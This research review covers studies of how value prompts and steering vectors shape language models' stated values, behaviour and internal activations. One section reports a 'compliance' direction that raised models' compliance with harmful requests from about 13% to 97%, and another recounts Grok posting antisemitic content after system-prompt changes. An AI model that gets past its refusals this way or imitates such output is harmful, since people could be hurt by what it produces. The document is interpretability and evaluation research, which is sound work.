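
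The researchers calculated how the nineteen values correlated across runs, then drew a map with strongly correlated values close together. On maps made from human data, the values form a rough circle. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to fit a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, then added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps.

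| Prompt | Distance from the human map (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|
| Value Anchor | 0.10–0.23 |
| Demographic details | 0.15–0.75 |
| Character sketch | 0.22–0.58 |
| Name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Basic | 0.42–0.92 |

The Value Anchor had the best or joint-best fit in every case except Gemma 2 27B at a temperature of 0.7, where demographic details did slightly better. The comparison favours it somewhat because it is the only prompt that deliberately moves each value in turn. Repeating the basic prompt produces little variation to correlate beyond sampling noise.

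Still, raising each value in turn produces a circle only if the anchors also change related values. If each anchor raised only its own value, and the nineteen anchors were used equally often, every pair of values would correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06, so no pair would be closer than any other.

Averaged over all the anchors, scores fell smoothly with distance from the anchored value in every model except Gemma 2 9B. The general popularity of some values can't explain this, because each value appears once at every distance in the average. But Rozen and colleagues compared the scores with the anchored value's score, not with the model's answers before prompting. The pattern would look the same if opposed values fell or if every value rose and the neighbours rose most. The average also doesn't show whether this holds for power in particular.

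Yehudai and colleagues repeated the test with the 40-item PVQ and seven models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They combined answers from their ten value prompts into simulated populations and scored their fit with human data on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fit was 0.79 when each prompt had an equal share of the population, and 0.83 when 53% of the population had no value prompt, to represent people without a dominant value. The largest models didn't have the best fit.

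### Politics, charity and everyday behaviour

Agreement among questionnaire answers would mean more if the same prompts also changed answers on other subjects. Yehudai and colleagues gave the models 50 yes-or-no statements per trait, covering politics, religion, ethics and personality. In Qwen3-235B, prompts for conservation values and openness to change had opposite effects across these traits, as did prompts for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Prompts for conservation and for self-enhancement (which includes power) increased agreement with conservative politics, which matches research on people.

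However, some of the political result comes from political wording in the prompts themselves. The universalism prompt mentions social justice, equality and environmental protection, and the security prompt mentions national security and social order. An effect from the power prompt would be more convincing because it has no such political vocabulary, but the researchers combined the values into four broad groups for this comparison, so the prompt's separate effect isn't shown.

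They also used five measures of behaviour and personality. For each, they calculated how the model's answers correlated with its ten value scores, then compared those correlations with the ones found in people. A figure of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measure | Average match across seven models |
|---|---|
| Keeping money or giving it to a partner and a charity | 0.78 |
| Frequency of 85 everyday behaviours | 0.73 |
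| Big Five personality questionnaire | 0.64 |
| Likelihood of donating to nine kinds of cause | 0.45 |
| Questionnaire on helping and sharing | 0.39 |

The models answered the value and behaviour questions separately, so they couldn't look back at earlier answers to make later ones consistent. But the best result is also the least reliable, because the human data for the money game came from only 46 business students. With so few people, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.15. The pattern also covers only ten values and one decision.

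None of the five measures records what a model does during a task. The everyday measure covers how often the respondent has done various things in the past year, which a model can answer only by making up a past for its persona. An agent given a power prompt might describe itself as domineering and still carry out its user's instructions as usual.

### An organised concept or a remembered theory

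A model could learn which motives go together from ordinary writing. Novels, news and biographies show, for example, that people who seek power often want success and rarely campaign for equality. If a prompt about power drew on these patterns, it would invoke something like the human concept. But Schwartz's theory also appears in textbooks and many papers, so a model might recognise one of the questionnaires and reproduce the theory's circle of values.

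Rozen and colleagues favour the first explanation because their prompt mentions one value and the model adjusts the others. But the anchors and the test both come from scales based on Schwartz's theory, so a model could still recall how they are related.

A model might also get the pattern from the definition in the prompt. Yehudai and colleagues' definition of power includes dominance, which conflicts with equality, and their definition of conformity includes restraint from actions that could harm others, which overlaps with benevolence. When they removed the definitions and only named the values, the four models they show results for only partly reproduced the expected pattern. This is some evidence that the definitions matter, and that models don't simply recall Schwartz's circle from a value's name. It doesn't rule out recall, since a word like "security" has many uses and a model might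 not connect it with Schwartz without the definition.

In another test, they replaced the value prompt with a completed PVQ, which contains neither the value's name nor its definition. The average match with human behaviour patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Three of the seven models, including Qwen3-235B, scored below 0.2, while GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher with the questionnaire than with the value prompt. So at least one model could connect a set of priorities to behaviour without being given the value's name or definition. But the questionnaire already contained answers for all ten values, so the model didn't have to work out which values go with power.

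A better control would describe someone's conduct in new words, for example by presenting a committee member who always wants the final say and hates being overruled. Researchers would then measure the other values through unfamiliar scenarios that share no vocabulary with the description or Schwartz's scales. They could also compare the model's answers with data from real people, who depart from the theory in irregular ways. If the answers fitted the theory's perfect circle better than they fitted the human data, the model would probably be reproducing the theory. If they also matched the irregularities, knowledge of people would be a better explanation.

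### Personas built from survey answers

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested a similar kind of inference with a different theory. The Inglehart–Welzel map places societies on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The researchers turned real people's answers to the survey items behind the map into short descriptions. They used these descriptions as personas for twelve models and asked the models other questions from the World Values Survey, such as how much confidence they had in the police.

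For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the average answers of the ten countries better than descriptions of age, education and similar traits did. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. Describing values in words also worked better than giving the model the same survey answers as examples. The models could therefore extend some stated values to opinions outside the prompt, though some of those opinions were close to the stated values. For instance, the map covers attitudes to religion, and one test question asked how important religion was in the respondent's life.

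The method depends on the model's inferences, some of which may be wrong. A description of a religious person might also suggest somebody old, rural or poor, and the model might answer questions about politics accordingly. Abels and colleagues varied how they produced the descriptions, including instructions meant to limit unintended inferences. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write them instead of GPT-5.4 made no significant difference. However, error in a country's average is an imprecise measure of this problem because mistakes about individuals can cancel out.

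The simulated answers also varied much less than real ones. To correct this, the researchers adjusted the probability p_k of each answer r_k:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(βr_k)

Raising T spreads the probabilities more evenly, and β keeps the average answer unchanged. This calibration made the spread of answers much more realistic, but it is applied after the model has answered, so it would not make a prompted assistant less stereotyped.

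Abels and colleagues acknowledge that models may know the Inglehart–Welzel framework unusually well because so many people have studied it. Their results therefore also leave open whether the models are relying on recall.

### When linked changes count as a cost

For a developer, a change in another value may be a side effect even if it fits the theory. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, count linked changes of any kind against an intervention because they make it less precise. Under the circle test, some of the same changes are evidence of success. If a prompt to reduce power also increased universalism, the result would match Schwartz's prediction but still count as a "tax".

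DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B rated actions in everyday social scenes before and after receiving a prompt meant to strengthen or suppress a value. The prompt contained a definition, a list of related ideas and two, four or eight example decisions, rather than only a value word. Some prompts failed even on their intended value. For example, prompts meant to suppress stimulation moved GPT-4o-mini in the wrong direction regardless of the number of examples.

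To measure the tax, Chen and Shen calculated the correlation R_uw between the change in value u and the change in value w across scenes. They summarised these correlations for all ten values as

nVAT = √(ΣR²_uw / 10)

Prompts that changed their target value by similar amounts sometimes had different scores, so looking only at the target value could miss differences between prompts. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most strongly linked to others.

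But the scores are low. Excluding each value's correlation with itself leaves 90 entries. If they all had size r, nVAT would be √(90r²/10), or 3r, so the reported scores of 0.09 to 0.15 imply typical correlations of only 0.03 to 0.05. Unrelated changes across the test set's roughly 80 scenes would typically correlate at about 0.11 by chance. If Chen and Shen instead used thousands of observations for each correlation, the links could be real but would be tiny. Their plots for individual values suggest somewhat stronger links, of roughly 0.08 to 0.18, but with 80 scenes these would still be hard to distinguish from chance. They report no chance baseline. The scores stayed similar when they resampled the scenes, but chance correlations would also mostly persist under resampling.

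Correlations between changes are also an imperfect measure for the circle test. If a prompt lowered power by 0.2 and raised universalism by 0.1 in every scene, the average changes would fit the theory, but the correlation would be undefined because neither change varies across scenes. Chen and Shen define a measure that avoids this problem by dividing the average change in each other value by the change in the target value, but their main results use correlations.

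In one of Chen and Shen's examples, a side effect contradicted the theory. At a crowded health fair, a model at first guided families to services and offered to watch their children. After a prompt to suppress power, it avoided "stepping in or directing others" and waited quietly. Under the theory, lower power should go with higher benevolence, but the model became less helpful. It may have treated organising people as a form of control. Chen and Shen chose this example because the change was large, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

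### Conformity and its components

If a prompt works by invoking a value, naming the value's components should have a similar effect to naming the value itself. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four values. For conformity, the components were following rules and not upsetting other people. The prompts asked for the answers of a person who values or rejects what is described, to varying degrees.

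Kim and colleagues scored each reply from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it). A judge model ranked the reply among five reference texts, and did this three times with different texts. Each reference text already had a score based on comparisons by several models. A statistical model then found the score that best explained the reply's ranks. If a reply consistently ranked above texts scored at 2 and below texts scored at 6, its score would fall between 2 and 6. The scale was built separately for each value, so equal scores for conformity and benevolence don't represent equally strong support.

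| Value | Components | Lowering: direct | Lowering: components | Raising: direct | Raising: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Rules, interpersonal | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Face (public image) | Power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

When the aim was to lower conformity, the direct prompt still produced replies that supported it, with a score of 4.7, while prompting through the components brought the score down to −1.7. No other gap in the table is larger than 1.5 points, and the two methods gave similar results when the aim was to raise conformity. Two methods can therefore agree when raising a value but differ when lowering it.

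Rejecting conformity as a whole could mean rejecting the restraint that stops people from harming others, and training may make models less likely to express that. Rejecting rules is a more ordinary attitude and might be easier for a model to express. Alternatively, two instructions may have a stronger effect than one. Kim and colleagues don't give margins of error for these figures or identify which model or models produced them, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the 6.4-point gap.

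They also prompted for several values at once, and two results give some evidence for the circle in free text. When a prompt strongly favoured universalism and strongly rejected benevolence, its neighbour on the circle, the support for universalism usually outweighed the rejection, and benevolence moved back towards neutral. With opposed values, models tended to express one at the expense of the other.

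A prompt about one value can also change a model's replies about another. In one case, the prompt described a person who rejects the well-being of people close to them, then asked whether to give up a luxury to donate to charity. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to donate and expressed contempt for charity in general, although the description mentioned only close relationships. In Schwartz's terms, a prompt to reject benevolence led the model to reject universalism as well. Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the part, so its low score for responsiveness to such prompts partly reflects refusals.

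### Whether human readers notice the change

Most of these results depend on a model's ratings of another model's text. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, checked such ratings against people's. Their prompts named and briefly defined the two values that mattered most to a particular user in a given situation. The prompts could also name relevant values the user considered unimportant, so that the model would play them down. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B.

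Fifty-one people each read ten pieces of advice, half with a value prompt and half without. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how strongly each piece expressed several values.

| Values | No value prompt | Value prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the prompt | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Others relevant to the situation | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant to the situation | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

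Readers noticed the intended change (p = 0.031), but it was small. Even without a value prompt, they rated the target values 1.21 points higher than irrelevant values, so the situation affected which values they saw in the reply much more than the prompt did.

The table shows no change in the other values, but it reports their average, so increases and decreases could have cancelled out. If a power prompt raised achievement by 0.3 and lowered universalism by 0.3, their average wouldn't change. Sorting the other values by their distance from the target would show whether this happened. If no other value moved, that would look like good discriminant evidence, but it would be a problem for the circle test.

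The readers' ratings correlated at 0.48 with those of the automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that both were responding to some of the same things, but the correlation is too weak for the judge to replace readers when differences are small. According to the automatic measures, replies were hardest to match to users who prioritised self-enhancement values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because models tend to be prosocial and cautious.

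A value prompt can also affect traits that aren't values. In a separate study with 52 people, ratings of how well a reply's reasoning supported its advice were 4.10 out of 5 without a value prompt and 4.04 with one. An automatic judge gave lower marks to prompted replies that served personal goals (3.68) than to those that served social ones (3.86). Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the judge may have penalised the values themselves. If so, a researcher using the judge could mistake a penalty for ambition for evidence that a power prompt makes a model reason badly.

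### Grok in July 2025

A deployed assistant can change far more than a small shift in ratings would suggest. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement four days later, xAI said that a software update had accidentally restored old instructions to the bot. It said the underlying language model wasn't the cause, and that experiments with the instructions had identified three lines as responsible. They told Grok to:

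- tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct
- understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- reply like a human, keep it engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging users ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread.

Only the first line describes anything like a value. "Tell it like it is" is close to honesty, but the rest of the sentence suggests a speaker who enjoys provoking people. Grok may have taken on other traits of that speaker, including bigotry. The instruction to reflect a post's tone is a simpler explanation, since a bot that copies an extremist thread can produce extremist posts without any change in the values it expresses elsewhere.

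xAI's statement gave no figures, so it is unclear how much each line contributed or whether any of them would have caused the failure alone. Another instruction complicates the story. Grok's public prompt had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on the day of the failure but didn't include it among the three it blamed.

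Testing all eight combinations of the three lines on the same model, in both neutral and extremist threads, would help separate these explanations. If the first line alone produced hateful posts in neutral threads, the likely cause would be the kind of speaker it suggests. If hateful posts appeared only in extremist threads, and only with the instruction to match the tone, imitation would explain them better.

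## What a model's internal activity shows about the concept invoked

An assistant told to be honest and one told to be careful may both disclose the skipped chapters, and researchers can't tell from the replies alone whether the two words had the same effect. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they can also examine the numbers the model calculates while producing a reply.

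A language model processes text in layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model used in many of these studies, each list has 3,584 numbers, so researchers treat it as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space.

Researchers use directions to read a model's activations or to change them. A probe predicts something about the text from an activation, such as whether the text concerns honesty. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations as a steering vector, which they did to change how much money Llama gave away in the dictator game. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. Successful steering shows that adding the direction changes the output, but prompts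 might normally change it in some other way.

### Computing a value direction

Han and colleagues computed directions for Schwartz's ten values from ordinary conversations. For each value, they:

1. had a model reply to messages drawn from a set of 26,334 that real users had sent to chatbots
2. used GPT-4o-mini to separate the replies that expressed the value from those that didn't
3. averaged the activations over all the tokens in each reply, at a given layer
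4. subtracted the average for one group of replies from the average for the other.

The result is a vector v:

v = mean activation (value expressed) − mean activation (value not expressed)

If activations had only two numbers, and replies that express security averaged (5, 2) while the others averaged (1, 3), v would be the difference, (4, −1). Averaging over many subjects removes most of what is peculiar to one reply, but it keeps anything that regularly accompanies the value. If replies that express security also tend to be more formal, v will partly represent formality.

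To test a direction, the researchers added it, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation of every token while the model answered new questions. Larger values of α changed the answers more but also damaged the model's general knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B they chose α = 4, the highest setting that lowered its MMLU score by less than 5 points. Steering at this strength raised PVQ scores by around two points. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores what a model does in text-based games, the power direction increased power-seeking and rule violations, and the benevolence direction reduced both. The game results are better evidence than the questionnaire scores, because the model could not produce them by agreeing with familiar words.

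Failed steering is harder to interpret. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested directions for 53 mathematical concepts in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a direction increased the internal signal for its concept in 36 of the 53 cases, but the concept's name hardly ever appeared in the text. The paper suggests that a text can express an emotion more or less intensely, but that mathematical concepts are too rigid for this. Values are probably more like emotions in this respect, but a weak effect on the text could still mean that the reply had little room to change.

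### When a direction follows a word

Prompts chosen to contrast a concept with its opposite usually differ in other ways too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example for truthfulness. One prompt requests an accurate factual summary of an event, and the other tells the model to make up plausible-sounding details. The prompts also differ in task, summarising or inventing, and only the first contains the words "accurate" and "factual". A direction computed from such pairs could represent any of these differences. Even if it didn't represent truthfulness, it would still predict which kind of prompt the model had received, and it might change the output.

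Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of moral content from that of the word "morally". They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity down into features, to look for features that distinguish moral prompts, which ended in "is morally", from neutral ones, which ended in phrases such as "is typically". In Llama-3.2-1B, one set of 91 features responded more to the word "morally" than to moral content. Its average activation was 0.150 on the moral prompts and 0.001 on the neutral ones. When the researchers swapped the last words, the average was 0.007 for moral content followed by "typically" and 0.096 for neutral content followed by "morally".

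The researchers then wrote new pairs of phrases, of which 227 passed a check by five human annotators. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in etiquette, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party, or in prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip. The rest describe good or bad things without judging anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. They showed these phrases to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and examined features in 14 autoencoders trained on seven of the models.

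In every autoencoder, the supposedly moral features responded to the harvest and similar phrases at 70% to 99% of their level for moral phrases, as long as "is morally" followed. Without that word, their response to moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33%. The researchers also tried other cue words:

| Words added to the phrase | Response of the "moral" features | Autoencoders in which moral phrases stand out from other norms |
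|---|---|---|
| "... is morally" | 100% | 12 of 14 |
| "... is ethically" | About 80% | 7 of 14 |
| "... is socially" | About 50% | 2 of 14 |
| "... is logically" | About 33% | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking, ... is" | Little more than with no cue | 9 of 14 |
| "... is" | Low | 3 of 14 |

The last column comes from a separate search for features that respond differently to moral phrases than to phrases about etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence. It counts the autoencoders in which such features outnumber those that distinguish some of those other norms from the rest.

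"Morally" and "ethically" are near-synonyms, so the top two rows are some of the closest evidence on how such words compare inside a model. The features respond to "ethically" almost as strongly as to "morally" and much less to "logically", so they aren't just matching one string of letters. Yet moral phrases stand out in fewer autoencoders with "ethically" than with "morally". This might reflect a real difference between the words, but the column only counts autoencoders that pass a threshold, and two of the 14 detect almost no relevant features under any wording.

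#### The heads that change the verdict

Liga and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They copied the output of one head at a time from the better version of a phrase into the worse version and measured how much the model's verdict changed. In each model, they picked ten heads with especially large effects on moral verdicts.

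Those heads were just as involved in other verdicts. Their share of the total effect on moral phrases, divided by their share on phrases about other norms, was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. Removing the ten heads reduced a typical model's preference for the better action by 23% on moral phrases and 28% on phrases about other norms. Replacing "morally" with "ethically" hardly changed the ratio, which was 1.12 with one word and 1.14 with the other when no example sentences came first. So the models use largely the same heads to judge a theft and a rude remark, whichever moral word the prompt contains.

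The models have information about which standard applies. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", they favoured the same standard as the annotators 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. This is better evidence of a specifically moral component than the original features provide, but the effect is small.

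Researchers who claim to have found a moral concept in a model need at least two controls. They have to compare moral content with other things people approve or disapprove of, and they have to keep the surrounding sentence the same across those comparisons, testing it with and without the moral word. If they only compare "Stealing is morally" with neutral sentences, they can't tell whether they have found a concept of morality, a general tendency to judge, or a response to the word "morally". For a claim about honesty, they would similarly need to compare honesty with traits such as politeness and carefulness, and to include texts in which someone is honest but no honesty word appears.

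The study's autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a phrase, so they may have missed a feature that does represent morality. The findings also may not apply to system prompts, where a value word is an instruction about how to behave. In the study, the models completed sentences instead of replying to a user, and "morally" specified the kind of judgement to make.

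### Prompted and unprompted values

Han and colleagues computed two directions for each value. For the unprompted direction, the model replied with an empty system prompt, so any value it expressed came from its training or the user's message. For the prompted direction, it first received one of the 500 system prompts that told it to prioritise the value. The two directions for a value overlapped, and both worked for steering. The researchers then subtracted from each direction the part it shared with the other and steered with what was left. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B in English, averaged over the ten values:

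| Direction added | Rise in PVQ score (6-point scale) | Rise in written answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 1.86 | 1.03 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 1.12 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.31 | 0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that prompted directions contain extra information that makes them better for steering. The questionnaire results support this, since the prompted direction kept over half its effect without its overlap with the unprompted direction, while the unprompted direction kept about an eighth. But when the model answered in its own words, both kept roughly half their effect, so the extra information may matter mostly for choosing an answer on a scale.

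Part of the difference between the prompted and unprompted directions seems to be vocabulary. When the model was steered towards achievement with the unprompted direction, its replies often used "work", "project" and "high". With the prompted direction, they more often used "achievement", "growth" and "goals". Individual neurons showed a similar contrast. Some neurons specific to unprompted achievement responded to descriptions of effort or of overcoming setbacks, even when the text didn't name the value. Neurons specific to prompted security more often responded to words like "warning" and "threat". A value prompt may make a model repeat the language of a value as well as act on it.

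#### A common push towards obedience

Another part of the prompted direction has little to do with any particular value. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each of ten values, and found that the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. They suspected that these differences represented compliance with instructions, so they added the average difference to models' activations while giving the models harmful requests and system prompts that encouraged compliance. On one set of requests, the compliance rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

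The researchers say the direction might make models more obedient or just less able to refuse. It also improved compliance with harmless instructions about grammatical gender in translation, which fits the obedience explanation better.

Sorting the replies by whether they expressed the value could explain why obedience appeared at all. In the prompted condition, every reply came after an instruction to prioritise the value, so the replies that expressed it were also the ones in which the model had obeyed. Subtracting the internal activity for the other replies would therefore capture both the value and obedience. Any other instruction might have produced the same obedience component.

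This complicates comparisons between wordings. "You are honest" and "You are truthful" could have similar internal effects partly because both are instructions, and "You are adventurous" might share that part of the effect. Han and colleagues averaged over all 500 system prompts, so their results can't show how much the wording matters.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Value words also tend to express approval, so if a model had only a vague idea of goodness, "honest", "generous" and "sincere" could all invoke it. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish different kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very moral to very immoral, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

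Many open-weight models let a sentence's moral value affect their grammar ratings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the two was 0.46. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors. A sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages got 9.29. Bad grammar didn't lower the moral ratings. The closed models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 nano, rated grammar without this bias.

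Prices gave a different result. When the sentences mentioned a watch or clock, GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.61 with the logarithm of the item's real price and at 0.46 with the morality of the action. The comparison with people is weaker here because Cho and colleagues used shop prices as the standard and didn't ask people for ratings. People, too, might say that a watch is worth less when it appears next to counterfeit cancer medicine.

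The researchers computed a direction in the models' activations for each kind of value by subtracting average activations, such as those for ungrammatical sentences from those for grammatical ones. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. Reversing the moral component of the activations made the model's ratings of grammar and price more accurate. At the best layer, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. The reversal did not affect ratings unrelated to value, such as those of animals' sizes.

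The intervention shows that moral information was interfering with the other ratings, but not that the model has one direction for everything good. In the middle layers, moral and economic value were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80 at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B), whereas a single scale of goodness would produce a positive correlation. Removing the moral component instead of reversing it had no reliable effect.

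None of these experiments used a value prompt, but they suggest a useful control, which is to test whether a value prompt also changes unrelated judgments such as writing quality. If "You are honest" makes a model give a grammatical sentence about a theft a lower score for writing, the word has affected something much broader than honesty.

### Schwartz's circle among the directions

If directions capture particular values rather than general approval, they should also differ from one another in the right way. Value prompts often change questionnaire answers in the pattern that Schwartz's circle predicts, and Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, looked for the same pattern in steering vectors. They used a version of the theory with 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next, so the predicted similarity between two values k steps apart is

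T = cos(18° × k)

The predicted similarity is about 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart, and −1 for opposites. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual similarities between the vectors for all 190 pairs of values.

The result depended on the method used to make the vectors. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the best of the methods that subtract average activations gave a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory. Methods that instead adjust a vector until the model prefers the desired answers gave correlations of 0.03 to 0.12, lower than the 0.22 for the model's activations without steering. Yet they were about as good at making the model choose answers that fit the intended value. A vector can therefore change behaviour as intended while having almost none of the structure expected of a concept of that value.

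The two kinds of vector also had different side effects. With the subtraction methods, steering towards one value tended to make models choose more answers that fit compatible values and fewer that fit opposed ones. The vectors adjusted for the desired answers had little of this effect. This difference remained when the researchers paraphrased every question and answer, so particular phrases are unlikely to have caused it.

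The match with the theory is only moderate, and the reported p-value of less than 10⁻¹³ overstates the evidence because the calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, when they come from only 20 vectors. Some training examples also had labels for several values, and shared examples would make the vectors for those values more alike. When the researchers favoured examples with a single label, the correlations fell but remained significant.

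Before comparing the 20 vectors, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted their average from each one, which removes anything the values have in common, such as approval. The circle they found could therefore exist alongside a large shared component. Han and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The parts shared by prompted and unprompted directions formed clusters that matched Schwartz's four groups fairly well, while the parts that differed, which seem to include obedience, did not form a circle.

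Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, made the structure less clear. The best correlation fell from 0.51 in the base model to 0.33 in its assistant version, which is the version people would give a value prompt.

### One contrast with helpfulness

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied what conflicts between values have in common. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for a five-star review of a cousin's café that the user has never visited. They specified in the system prompt which value should come first, then reversed the order in a second version. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and the difference between the two scores showed which value the reply favored.

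For each pair of values, the researchers found the direction that best predicted the winner. They then extracted the main axis common to these directions and gave every value a position on it, called a loading. With a single axis, the predicted margin between values i and j is

m = (λ_i − λ_j) × z

where λ_i and λ_j are the loadings and z is how far along the axis the model's activation lies. Suppose honesty has a loading of 0.4, privacy 0.3 and helpfulness −0.7. The gap between honesty and helpfulness is then 1.1, while the gap between honesty and privacy is only 0.1. (These figures are invented.) The same axis would say a lot about whether a reply is honest at the expense of helpfulness and very little about whether it is honest at the expense of privacy.

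Che and Wu used the axis to predict outcomes for pairs of values whose results they had left out when constructing it. Across five models, the average accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. When the conflict involved helpfulness or autonomy (the user's freedom to decide), the predictions were almost as good as ones trained on the pair itself. They were worse for conflicts between protective values, such as honesty against privacy or fairness against privacy. The directions for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy aligned with the axis at 0.33 to 0.65, compared with 0.00 to 0.32 for most conflicts between protective values.

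Steering gave similar evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering directions built without any data on the target pair of values shifted the balance between them by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for a direction fitted to that pair and 3.2 for a random one. Even a direction fitted to a different pair moved the balance by more than 10 points in 86% of tests.

Different value words probably invoke, to some extent, the same contrast between giving users what they ask for and holding back for some other reason. In the manuscript example, "honest", "fair" and "responsible" might each make the assistant less eager to please. The contrast involves more than refusing, because removing the direction associated with refusals left most of the axis's predictive power intact.

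But the choice of conflicts made this axis easy to find. Nine of the ten original pairs set some value against helpfulness or autonomy, so they were likely to have that opposition in common. The weaker results for protective values may also come partly from poorer data. In the Qwen models, the judge found a clear winner in only 45.6% of replies to those conflicts, compared with 81.2% for the original ten pairs. One contrast also did not explain everything. Steering with a direction fitted to each pair moved the balance by 85.7 points for privacy against autonomy but only 18.0 for fairness against helpfulness.

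Each priority rule had three wordings when it appeared in a long list of principles and five when it stood alone. Che and Wu pooled the results across wordings, which makes their findings less dependent on one phrase but hides any difference between phrases.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a comparable shared dimension among personas. It computed directions for many roles and traits, and these seem to vary mainly in how closely the persona resembles the model's default assistant. Two value prompts could therefore produce similar internal activity because both keep the model close to its usual manner, or because both move it far away.

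### Values in texts that don't name them

Some directions respond to more than a cue word. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including curiosity, integrity and courage, on abstract explanations written by GPT-4o, then applied them to stories about concrete events. One story, which never uses the word "curiosity", describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours working out its faded entries. In all six models, the probes responded more strongly to stories about their own value than to stories about the others. The probes showed the same pattern when applied to the reasoning behind decisions.

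A detector for the word "curiosity" couldn't have done this alone. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) provides similar evidence for personality, since the features it selected still distinguished traits after heavy paraphrasing. For conscientiousness, the difference in how often the feature was active was 316 in the original 500 pairs of texts and 329 in the paraphrased pairs.

The ten values in *BACH-V* are easy to tell apart. They include patriotism and rest, so a probe could succeed by recognising a broad topic. The test did not require a probe to distinguish honesty from truthfulness, or even from loyalty.

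When Zhang, Kang and colleagues steered models with the same directions, the models' decisions and their judgements of whether an event involved a value changed, but their interpretations of the abstract explanations did not. The researchers take this to mean that a model's abstract understanding of a value is a stable anchor. A simpler explanation is that the abstract texts made the answer obvious. For the events, the researchers kept only cases where the model's initial judgement was not strong, which made those judgements easier to change by steering.

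Descriptions of values can also be a poor guide to what a model learns about them. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four models on one value at a time, using values from the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. They measured how training on each value changed the model's adherence to 66 values, and tried to predict these changes. Similarity between the values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with the actual changes, while the best methods based on internal activity reached 0.45. These methods compared activations, or the changes training would make to them, on example replies that supported or opposed a value.

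Two values that seem similar may therefore have quite different effects, and comparing a model's internal activity could show this better than comparing what the words mean. However, Liu and colleagues trained the models instead of prompting them, and their list of values probably contained few near-synonyms because they had removed duplicates.

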